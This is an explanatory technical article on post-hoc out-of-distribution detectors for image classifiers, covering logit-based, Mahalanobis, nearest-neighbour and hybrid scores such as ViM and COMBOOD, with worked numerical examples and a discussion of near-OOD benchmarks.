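# Out-of-distribution detectors that combine several scores, and what they gain on near-OOD data

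## Background: detecting inputs from unknown classes

An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes it learned in training, even when the image shows something else. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of these classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. OOD detection is the task of flagging OOD inputs. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they use the outputs of an already trained classifier without changing its weights. They compute one number for each input, the OOD score, and flag the inputs with high scores. A hybrid detector combines two or more different scores into one. For example, ViM combines the classifier's raw class scores with a measurement on the network's internal representation of the image, and COMBOOD combines two kinds of distance between an image and the training data. Detectors usually have the most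 trouble with near-OOD data, which are images of unknown classes that resemble the known ones, so a second score would be most useful there.

### From image to OOD score

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose a network trained on these classes receives a photograph of an apple. Its earlier layers turn the pixels into a feature, a vector of numbers that summarises the image (512 numbers in ResNet-18, a common small network). The last layer turns the feature into ten logits, one raw score per class. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives ten positive numbers that sum to one.

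Suppose the apple receives a logit of 3 for frog, 1 for bird and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and eight ones, which sum to 30.8, so the classifier outputs "frog" with a probability of 65%. It cannot output "none of the above", because the ten probabilities must sum to one whatever the picture shows. The exponential also exaggerates differences between logits, so raising the frog logit from 3 to 5 increases the probability to 93%.

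Neural networks can assign a high probability to one class even when the input belongs to none of the classes they were trained on. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs from SUN, a dataset of scenes, and its top class received a probability of 72% on average. A classifier of handwritten digits gave its top class a probability of 91% on random noise.

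A detector gives the apple a single score, the simplest being one minus the top softmax probability, here 0.35. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in an equivalent form, and the field still uses it as its baseline, called maximum softmax probability (MSP). The detector then compares the score with a threshold, so it flags the apple if the threshold is 0.30 but accepts it as a frog if the threshold is 0.40. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the same rule, with a threshold that depends on the case, in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the benchmark that most later papers on hybrid detectors share. One common choice is the threshold at which 95% of ID images pass, so that the detector wrongly flags one ID image in twenty.

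A score can distinguish OOD images from ID images even when the network is 72% confident about scenes it has no class for. The score only has to be higher for OOD images than for ID images, and the network is usually still more confident about ID images. On the same pairing of CIFAR-10 with SUN scenes, the baseline separated the two groups with an AUROC of 95%.

### AUROC and FPR95

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID input. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For a small sample, one can calculate it by comparing every OOD score with every ID score. If three ID images have scores of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50, and three OOD images have scores of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the OOD score is higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is about 78%.

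| | ID 0.10 | ID 0.35 | ID 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD 0.30 | higher | lower | lower |
| OOD 0.60 | higher | higher | higher |
| OOD 0.90 | higher | higher | higher |

The OOD image scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 7/9, or about 78%. The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images flagged by mistake as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under this curve is also 7/9 for these six scores.

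The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing. It also stays the same if one swaps which group is called "positive" and flips the sign of the scores, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. They add that the measure is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. If 10 images in 1,000 are OOD, and a threshold catches 8 of them while flagging 5% of the rest, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for its 8 correct ones. The AUROC does not reflect this imbalance because it ignores how rare OOD images are.

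FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and its value depends on which group counts as positive. If ID is positive, FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of ID images pass. If OOD is positive, it is the share of ID images flagged by mistake when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. Lower is better in both cases. With only three images per group, "95%" has to mean all three. Letting all three ID images pass puts the threshold just above 0.50, where one of the three OOD images also passes, so FPR95 is 33%. Catching all three OOD images puts the threshold at 0.30, where two of the three ID images are flagged, so FPR95 is 67%.

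Some papers count ID as positive, and others count OOD as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count ID as positive. They report that their detector ODIN cut the error from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet classifier of CIFAR-10, where the error is the share of cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures that pass as CIFAR-10 when 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 pictures pass. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the same convention. The OpenOOD benchmark changed its convention between releases. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, describe ID as positive, but Zhang and colleagues describe OOD as positive in version 1.5. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies switch between the two conventions without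 explanation, even when they cite one another. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that some papers never state which they use. An FPR95 copied from one paper into another's table may therefore measure something else, so the AUROC is safer to compare.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

All of these figures depend on which unknown images are used to test the detector. Far-OOD images are clearly different from the known classes, as a close-up of a woven texture is from an airplane. Near-OOD images look like things the classifier might well have learned. OpenOOD v1.5 specifies near-OOD and far-OOD datasets for each of four sets of known classes, and averages the AUROC over the datasets in each group. The largest set, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals, and ImageNet-200 contains 200 of them.

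| Known classes (ID) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR, image content separates near-OOD from far-OOD datasets. The near-OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show particular objects, such as bottles and apples, as CIFAR-10 does. Among the far-OOD datasets, MNIST and SVHN show digits, Textures shows surface patterns, and Places365 shows scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR.

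That approach fails for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that nearly any photograph resembles some of them. Zhang and colleagues considered a division by meaning too ambiguous, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, with the harder ones in the near group. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these groups and describes the ImageNet division in the same terms.

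"Near-OOD" has two meanings, which can group datasets differently. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the MSP baseline reaches a higher AUROC on the near group than on the far one (80.3% against 77.8%), which would be very unlikely if the groups were based on difficulty. On ImageNet, SSB-hard and NINCO count as near-OOD because the detectors of the time did badly on them, so those detectors' low near-OOD scores are partly due to the grouping.

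The ImageNet datasets also differ considerably from one another. In OpenOOD v1.5, SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built it for *In or Out?* by inspecting every image and discarding any that showed an object from the 1,000 known classes, even in the background. Among the far-OOD datasets, iNaturalist has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species, Textures has 5,640 images of 47 patterns, and OpenImage-O has about 17,600 images that human labellers judged to be OOD.

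Bitterwolf and colleagues took such care because some images in the older datasets contain objects from known classes. In random samples of 400 images from each dataset, the share with a known object was 41.6% for SSB-hard, 25.6% for Textures, 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for iNaturalist. Some of these images belong to a category that overlaps with a known class, such as rainbow lorikeet and lorikeet. Others include a known object by accident, such as a plate in a photograph of table knives.

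These numbers are large for a test of unknown classes, and they could lower even a flawless detector's AUROC. Suppose such a detector scores the 41.6% exactly as it scores ordinary ID images. It ranks the other 58.4% of SSB-hard correctly in every comparison with an ID image, but the 41.6% in only half of them, so its AUROC is about 79%. Real detectors are less consistent, and the share in the OpenOOD v1.5 selection may differ somewhat from the sample, so 79% is not a strict upper limit. Still, a better classifier can lose points for correctly recognising a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A strong vision transformer confidently predicts "orange", a known class, and the benchmark counts an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counts as correct.

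### New classes and new appearances

An image can depart from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift it shows a new class, such as an apple for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Under covariate shift it shows a known class that looks different, such as a blurred dog or a dog in a cartoon. With *x* for the image and *y* for its label, covariate shift changes the distribution of images, *P*(*x*), but not *P*(*y* | *x*). The cleanest definition of semantic shift is that the test labels and the training labels do not overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead defines it as a change in *P*(*y* | *x*) with *P*(*x*) held fixed, which is hard to apply literally because photographs of a new class are also new images. The paper is right, though, that the two shifts are separate axes and that an ordinary test mixes them. For example,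 scenes from Places differ from ImageNet photographs in both content and appearance.

OOD detection here concerns only semantic shift, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID if dogs are a known class. However, detector scores can also change when the class stays the same. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, show this with a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. ViM first ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the images in a set of unknown classes. After they zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence, but ViM ranked it as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images. With the MSP baseline, the percentage barely changed, ending at 95.3%.

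The same paper also has broader tests than the single ostrich example. Its 31,807 unknown images, in 637 classes, come from ImageNet-21K so that they match ImageNet-1K in style but differ in content. When the known images were artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (the ImageNet-R dataset), ViM's AUROC fell to 35.9% and the baseline's to 48.0%, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. A value below 50% means that the detector more often gave the higher OOD score to an artistic rendition of a known class than to a photograph of an unknown one. The paper also tests several detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so the AUROC should be near 50% on all images. It was near 50% for the unknown-class photographs, but the detectors consistently classified blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID.

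On OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from a different source than ImageNet's, ViM beat the baseline by 4.3 points of AUROC over those 13 networks. On the style-matched set, both scored 79.8%. Some of ViM's advantage on OpenImage-O may therefore have come from detecting a different kind of photograph.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that existing detectors rely mostly on covariate shift, which works well on far-OOD data, where appearance and content change together, but fails on near-OOD data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorted subsets of ImageNet-21K by the size of each shift and found that most detectors did best where semantic shift was large and covariate shift was small. These accounts are hard to reconcile, since covariate shift helps detection in the first and hinders it in the second. But in both, covariate shift affects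 the scores, so an AUROC is ambiguous when a dataset contains both shifts.

The near-OOD groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Each contains one dataset from the same source as the known images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection, and SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K. NINCO comes mostly from other sources, including iNaturalist's photographs of species, so some difference in style may remain. OpenOOD v1.5 also offers a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted, restyled and resampled images of known classes to the ID data. In this test, most detectors lose more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K.

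The two shifts can be hard to tell apart. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle, that receives a picture of a cat. The cat's label makes it a new class, but if the network has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, as it may have, the cat is just an unusual-looking animal.

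## Kinds of score: logits, distances, parametric and non-parametric

A post-hoc detector can use the logits or the features one layer earlier. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) sorts existing scores this way, with softmax probabilities as a third source. Scores also differ in how they describe the training data. A parametric score summarises the data in a fixed set of fitted numbers, such as a mean and a covariance, and the training images can then be deleted. A non-parametric score keeps the training examples and compares each new image with them directly.

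The two questions are independent. The Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance both use features but describe the training data differently, and one could also compute a nearest-neighbour distance between logits. In the formulas below, *z* is the feature of a new image, a vector of *D* numbers, and *l*ⱼ is the image's logit for class *j*, one of *C* classes. As before, a larger score means "more likely OOD", so some signs differ from those in the original papers.

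### Scores computed from logits

In symbols, the MSP baseline is:

MSP score = 1 − maxⱼ *p*ⱼ

The energy score uses all the logits before softmax:

energy score = −log Σⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ)

For the apple from the background section, the exponentials of the ten logits sum to 30.8, so the energy score is −3.43. If all ten logits rose by 5, the MSP score would stay at 0.35, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score also depends on their overall level, so it would fall to −8.43, making the apple look much more familiar.

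Both scores take almost no extra computation, since they need only the *C* logits that the classifier already computes. They also need no training data, which makes them easy to deploy. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) point out in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the scores therefore ignore how the training features are distributed.

Logit-based scores miss unknown images that produce confident logits. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) describe near-OOD images as a typical case, because an image that resembles a known class can easily produce a high logit for it. However, they found logit-based scores to be the most consistent group across network architectures.

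### What the logits leave out

The last layer computes the logits as *l* = *Wz* + *b*, where *W* is a matrix with *C* rows and *D* columns and *b* is a fixed vector. The null space of *W* is the set of feature directions that *W* maps to zero. Moving a feature along such a direction does not change its logits.

Suppose a network has three-dimensional features and two classes, and its logits are the first two coordinates of the feature vector. The features (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 9) both give logits of 4 and 1, so the classifier assigns 95% probability to the first class in both cases, and any score computed from the logits alone is also identical. If the third coordinate was close to zero for all training images, a score computed from the features could reveal that the 9 is unusual.

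When *D* is larger than *C*, the null space has at least *D* − *C* dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 feature dimensions and ten classes, so at least 502 directions in its feature space have no effect on its logits. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) detects outliers by flagging inputs whose features lie largely in the null space. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper also shows that one can alter an image heavily while keeping the change in its feature within the null space. The altered image resembles none of the known classes, but the classifier remains confident.

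The null-space argument does not apply equally to all networks. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K has 2,048 feature dimensions and 1,000 classes, which leaves at least 1,048 ignored directions. Swin-B, a vision transformer, has 1,024 dimensions, which guarantees only 24. ViT-B/16, another transformer, has 768 dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. Its last layer maps to a larger space, although Wang and colleagues write as though the last layer always maps to a smaller one. A logit-based score can still lose information with ViT-B/16 by compressing 1,000 logits into one number, but the null-space argument does not cover that loss.

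The feature contains all the information in the logits, since one can compute the logits from it using *W* and *b*. A feature-based score may still fail to use that information. The null-space score, for example, measures only how much of the feature the classifier ignores, regardless of which class the image resembles. Wang and colleagues report that, with a BiT network (a large pre-trained ResNet) and ImageNet-1K as the known classes, this score had an AUROC of 95.5% on Textures, higher than the logit-based scores. It did worse on iNaturalist, and they suggest that its plant photographs require finer distinctions between classes.

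### Distances to a fitted Gaussian

The Mahalanobis distance does take account of the classes. In the usual version, which goes back to work by Lee and colleagues in 2018, one computes the mean training feature *μ*ⱼ of each class and a single covariance matrix *M* for all classes together. The covariance matrix records how much the features vary in each direction around their class means. The squared distance to class *j* is

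*d*ⱼ(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*ⱼ)ᵀ *M*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ⱼ)

and the OOD score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. The inverse matrix *M*⁻¹ measures each offset relative to the usual variation in its direction. If the features vary with a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, an offset of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 9 in the second.

This is a parametric score, and the computation and memory it needs depend on *D* and *C* but not on the number of training images. Pasarkar and Dieng estimate that it takes on the order of *CD*² operations per image, although rescaling the feature by the covariance once, before comparing it with the class means, reduces this to about *D*² + *CD*. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, the means and the matrix contain about 6 million numbers.

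The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. It can fail on near-OOD data even when both assumptions hold. Suppose the features have 512 dimensions and fit the model exactly. The squared distance from an ID image to its own class mean is then 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. If an unknown class adds 20 to this distance, the increase is easy to miss because it is less than one standard deviation. But if the increase is all in ten directions, it would be obvious in a distance computed from those ten alone, which would average 10 with a standard deviation of 4.5.

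Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. The unknown images were further away in the 120 directions where the features varied most. In the remaining directions, known and unknown images had similar distances, and together those directions swamped the difference. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance *d*₀ to one Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class:

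relative score = minⱼ [*d*ⱼ(*z*) − *d*₀(*z*)]

In a direction where the classes do not differ, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. The method requires one more mean and one more matrix. With a Wide ResNet 28-10, the AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0% on this pair of datasets, and from 88.5% to 89.7% with their roles reversed. MSP, the simplest logit score, had 80.1% and 89.3%. The lead over it was therefore under one point in both cases, and most of the gain made up for a weakness of the plain distance.

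The relative distance did not help every network. With a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and the relative one 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning leaves few directions that the known and unknown images share. The subtraction can also miss unknown images that are unusual only in directions where the known classes do not differ, because the two distances being subtracted rise by about the same amount and the relative score barely changes.

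*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined what happens when the Mahalanobis score's assumptions fail. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the features of one class should all have nearly the same length. In a SwinV2-B network for ImageNet-1K, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. Images with short features received low OOD scores whether their class was known or not, so many unknown images were accepted as ID. Images of a single colour can be an extreme case, because they often activate the network only weakly and so produce short features. On ten of 17 sets of such simple synthetic images, the Mahalanobis score for SwinV2-B accepted more than 10% of the images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

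Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance, and does the same to each new feature vector. This adds almost no computation. With this change, SwinV2-B failed on none of the 17 sets, and its FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, with ID as the positive class. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OpenOOD datasets, near and far combined, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. FPR95 rose for three networks: a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, whose feature lengths Müller and Hein describe as already well behaved.

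Mahalanobis++ cannot detect an unknown image whose feature has an ordinary direction and an unusual length. It still uses only the distance to the nearest class, which discards the contrast between that distance and the distances to the other classes. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) observed with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that this contrast is weaker for OOD images than for ID images, which tend to be close to one class mean and far from all the others.

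### Distances to stored examples

The *k*-nearest-neighbour distance needs no assumption about the shape of a class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide every feature by its length, store the training features, and use the distance to the *k*-th closest one as the OOD score:

kNN score = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

Here *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest stored feature. In the experiments, *k* was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. When *k* is above 1, a single stray training image near a new image is not enough to make the new image look familiar.

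Part of their evidence against the Gaussian is that the features of every class failed a formal test of normality at the 5% level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with thousands of images per class, such a test can reject a distribution that is close enough to Gaussian for a detector to work well. How much the misfit affects the detector also depends on where it occurs.

Suppose a class "ship" has two parts, such as sailing boats and container ships, and the features have only two dimensions. Four training features surround (−3, 0), at (−3.5, ±0.5) and (−2.5, ±0.5), and four surround (3, 0), at (2.5, ±0.5) and (3.5, ±0.5). The mean of all eight is (0, 0), in the gap between the parts. Their variance is 9.25 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The table compares the squared Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the nearest training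 feature (*k* = 1), and omits the division by length to keep the geometry simple.

| Feature | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| The eight training features | 1.68 or 2.32 | 1.00 (to the next one) |
| (3, 0), inside one part | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0), in the gap | 0 | 2.55 |
| (3, 1.3), just above one part | 7.73 | 0.94 |

The Gaussian treats the gap as the most typical place, although no training image lies there, while the nearest-neighbour score gives it a high value. A crescent-shaped class would cause the same problem for the Gaussian, because the class mean can lie in the hollow of the crescent. At (3, 1.3) the two scores disagree in the opposite direction. The nearest-neighbour score is not unusual, since a training feature lies within 0.94. The Gaussian score is high because the training features vary little vertically, and a height of 1.3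 is 2.6 standard deviations from the mean. If each threshold is the highest value among the training features, each score flags one of these two points and misses the other.

A parametric model could account for the gap by fitting two Gaussians to the class, but it is hard to know in advance which classes need two. Müller and Hein say that attempts to use such mixtures as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet have not succeeded so far. It is also unclear how often real classes have such a gap. Long training tends to pull the features of each class together around their mean, an effect known as neural collapse, and a fully collapsed class has no gap.

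A detector that doesn't fit a distribution to the training features has to store and search them. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, the stored features take up about 10 gigabytes, some 400 times as much as the means and covariance matrix used by the Mahalanobis score. An exact search compares the new feature with every stored one. Sun and colleagues say that approximate search takes only milliseconds even with billions of images, and that their method avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable.

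The main weakness of distance scores is that distances in a high-dimensional space can stop being informative. Yang and colleagues point to hubness, where a few stored features become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, so that unknown images appear close to the training data. Performance also depends on which training examples the detector stores. With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K, they measured an average AUROC across eight OOD datasets of 77.8% when the detector stored all the training features, 44.8% when it stored 1% of them, and 37.0% when it stored 10%. Since storing 10% gave a worse result than storing 1%, a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the drop.

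### Where ViM and COMBOOD fit

ViM combines the energy score, a logit-based score, with the size of the feature's residual. The residual is the part of the feature outside the subspace that holds most of the training features' variation. Both scores are parametric because they rely on the classifier's weights and the fitted subspace, not on stored training examples.

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds a non-parametric nearest-neighbour score to a parametric Mahalanobis score, and neither uses logits. The nearest-neighbour score uses the normalised feature from the layer before the classifier, while the Mahalanobis score uses the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer.

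| Score | Information from | Description of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy | logits | none beyond the classifier itself |
| Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | features | fitted means and covariance |
| kNN | features | stored examples |
| ViM | logits and features | fitted subspace and scale |
| COMBOOD | features from several layers | fitted mean and covariance, plus stored examples |

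So "hybrid" covers two different ideas, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. If ViM improves on energy, this may be because the residual supplies information that the logits lacked. That explanation does not apply to COMBOOD, which instead argues that the last feature loses detail from earlier layers, and that dividing it by its length removes its magnitude, some of which the extreme values restore.

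The literature has no settled labels for these methods. Kim and Yoon list ViM among the logit-based methods, Pasarkar and Dieng discuss it with the feature-space methods, and Yang and colleagues call it a hybrid but put COMBOOD in a separate "score combination" category.

### Why merging two scores might help

Wang and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis that combining features and logits would improve detection on a broader range of OOD images. Spelled out, the argument for any hybrid detector needs three premises:

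1. The two scores fail on different inputs.
2. Their failures are not too strongly correlated.
3. The merging rule keeps the useful part of each score.

There is good evidence that different scores fail on different inputs, at least across whole datasets. Sun and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on the same ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with ID as positive. The Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on SVHN's house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but the nearest-neighbour distance had the lower FPR95 on Places365 (47.8% against 83.5%). Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no detector performed best on every dataset in OpenOOD v1.5.

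Those two datasets are far-OOD, though, and a difference between them may not carry over to near-OOD images. With a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.7% for Mahalanobis++ and 83.5% for energy on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, which is near-OOD here, Mahalanobis++ had 71.6% and energy 79.2%. Mahalanobis++, the distance score, was better on SVHN, the easier dataset, where detection needed less improvement.

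Even if two scores sometimes fail on different images, they may fail together too often for combining them to be worthwhile. Suppose each of two detectors misses 20% of the OOD images. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%, but if they miss the same images, the second detector adds nothing. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of ID images, independently of the other, together they flag almost 10%, so one has to raise the thresholds, which loses part of the gain.

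This premise is least likely to hold for near-OOD images, because both scores usually come from one network. If the network gives a wolf nearly the same penultimate-layer feature as a dog, the wolf's logits will also be nearly those of a dog, and its feature will be close to both the dog mean and the stored dog features. Every score computed from that feature then fails. A score that also uses earlier layers has a better chance of detecting the wolf if those layers still separate the two animals.

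Yang and colleagues object that COMBOOD takes both of its parts from the same feature, so they degrade together. But the version that Rajasekaran and colleagues found to work best uses different features for the two parts. Yang and colleagues themselves mention, when they compare computational requirements, that their nearest competitor among the score combinations has to read all the activation layers. Parts that use different features can still fail together, so how often this happens needs to be measured.

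The merging rule matters because adding two scores can hide an outlier that one of them detects. In the two-part class above, the nearest-neighbour score detects the point in the gap, with 2.55 against 1.00 for the training features. Adding the two distances gives the gap point 0 + 2.55 = 2.55 and the training features 2.68 or 3.32, so the sum ranks the gap point as more familiar than every training feature. The point just above one part is still detectable, with a total of 8.67.

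Rescaling fixes this example. If each distance is first divided by its highest value among the training features, the gap scores 2.55 and the training features score at most 2.00, so the sum detects both unusual points. Scores in real detectors can differ in scale much more than these two distances do. Yang and colleagues report that the sum inside the energy score's logarithm is typically between 5 and 30, while the cosine similarity they combine with the energy score lies between −1 and 1. Without rescaling, the energy score would determine the result in nearly every case.

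## ViM: a virtual class built from the feature residual

ViM handles the difference in scale by turning its feature-based score into one more logit. A classifier with ten classes gets an eleventh, "virtual" class, whose logit is large when the image's feature has a large residual. Softmax is then applied to all eleven logits, and the probability of the virtual class is the OOD score. Wang and colleagues scale the virtual logit so that, over the training images, it is on average as large as the highest ordinary logit.

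### The algorithm

As before, *z* is a feature of *D* numbers and the classifier computes *C* logits as *l* = *Wz* + *b*. ViM has six steps:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space to *o* = −*W*⁺*b*, where *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*. The logits are then *W*(*z* − *o*), with no bias left over.
2. Stack the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix *X* and compute the eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X*. The *m* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace.
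3. Put the remaining *D* − *m* eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix *R*. The size of the residual is *r* = ‖*R*ᵀ(*z* − *o*)‖.
4. Compute *α*, the mean of the highest logit over the training images divided by the mean of *r* over the same images.
5. Append the virtual logit *l*₀ = *αr* to the *C* ordinary logits.
6. Apply softmax to all *C* + 1 logits. The probability of the virtual class is the ViM score.

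ViM computes the origin, the subspace and *α* once per network. For each new image, it needs about as much extra computation as the classifier's last layer.

The earlier network had three-dimensional features, and its logits were the first two coordinates. Adding biases of 1 and −2 to the logits moves the origin to (−1, 2, 0). A feature (3, 3, 9) then has logits of 4 and 1, and the shift turns it into (4, 1, 9), so the logits are again the first two coordinates. If the third coordinate was close to zero for all training images, the principal subspace with *m* = 2 is the plane of the first two coordinates, and this feature's residual is 9. A feature (3, 3, 0) has the same logits but a residual of 0.

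The shift makes the virtual logit comparable in form to the others. An ordinary logit is the inner product of the shifted feature with one row of *W*. The virtual logit uses a subspace instead of a row, and takes the length of the feature's projection onto it instead of an inner product. Because it is a length, it cannot be negative, unlike an ordinary logit.

Step 1 removes the bias exactly only if *W* maps some feature vector to *b*. This holds when the rows of *W* are linearly independent, which requires at least as many feature dimensions as classes. ViT-B/16 has fewer feature dimensions than classes, so the shift generally removes its bias only approximately. The shift changes only the point from which ViM measures the residual, because the logits in the score come from the classifier with its bias included.

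Wang and colleagues estimated the principal subspace from 200,000 training images. They set *m* to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 feature dimensions and to 512 for the others. That leaves 1,048 residual dimensions for BiT, the large ResNet used for their main result, and 256 for ViT-B/16.

### The energy score plus a residual term

The softmax in step 6 is not essential. Write *S* for the sum of the exponentials of the ordinary logits, Σⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ). Then

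ViM = exp(*αr*) / (*S* + exp(*αr*))

so 1/ViM − 1 = *S* / exp(*αr*). Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log(1/ViM − 1) = *αr* − log *S*

The left side increases with the ViM score, so the two rank images in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR95. On the right, −log *S* is the energy score. ViM therefore ranks images by the energy score plus *α* times the size of the residual.

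pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vim*, part of an open library of OOD detectors, computes this sum directly and never applies the softmax. This also has a numerical advantage. In single-precision arithmetic the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the sum exceeds about 17, so very unusual images would tie, whereas the sum still ranks them.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and *α* = 2. The table follows three images, with numbers invented for the purpose.

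| Image | Logits | Residual | Virtual logit | log *S* | *αr* − log *S* | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | 6, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 | 6.01 | −2.01 | 0.12 |
| Near-OOD | 6, 1, 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.01 | −1.61 | 0.17 |
| Far-OOD | 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 10 | 3.41 | 6.59 | 0.999 |

The far-OOD image is easy to detect because, compared with the known image, its lower logits add 2.6 to the sum and its larger residual adds 6.0. The near-OOD image has the same logits as the known one, so MSP and energy give both the same score, and ViM can separate them only by the 0.2 difference in their residuals.

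How well a difference of 0.2 separates the two groups depends on how much residuals vary within each group. If all images in both groups had these logits, and their residuals were normally distributed with means of 2 and 2.2, the AUROC would be about 68% with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group and about 92% with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The ViM score is a softmax output, but it is not the probability that an image is OOD. *α* is set so that a typical training image has a virtual logit about as large as its highest ordinary logit, so its ViM score can come close to 0.5. The threshold therefore has to come from the scores of known images.

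Setting *α* this way matches the averages of the two terms, but it does not guarantee that they affect the ranking equally, because the ranking depends on how much each term varies from image to image. If the residual term varied by 0.4 around its average and log *S* by 2, the energy score would determine most comparisons.

### What neither term measures

ViM's residual covers directions in which the training features vary little. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) point out in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these can differ from the directions the classifier ignores. They examined the feature direction that raises all logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, this direction aligned with many of the directions in which the training features varied most. The residual would therefore largely miss a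 change along it, but ViM would still pick up the change through its energy score, which depends on the overall level of the logits.

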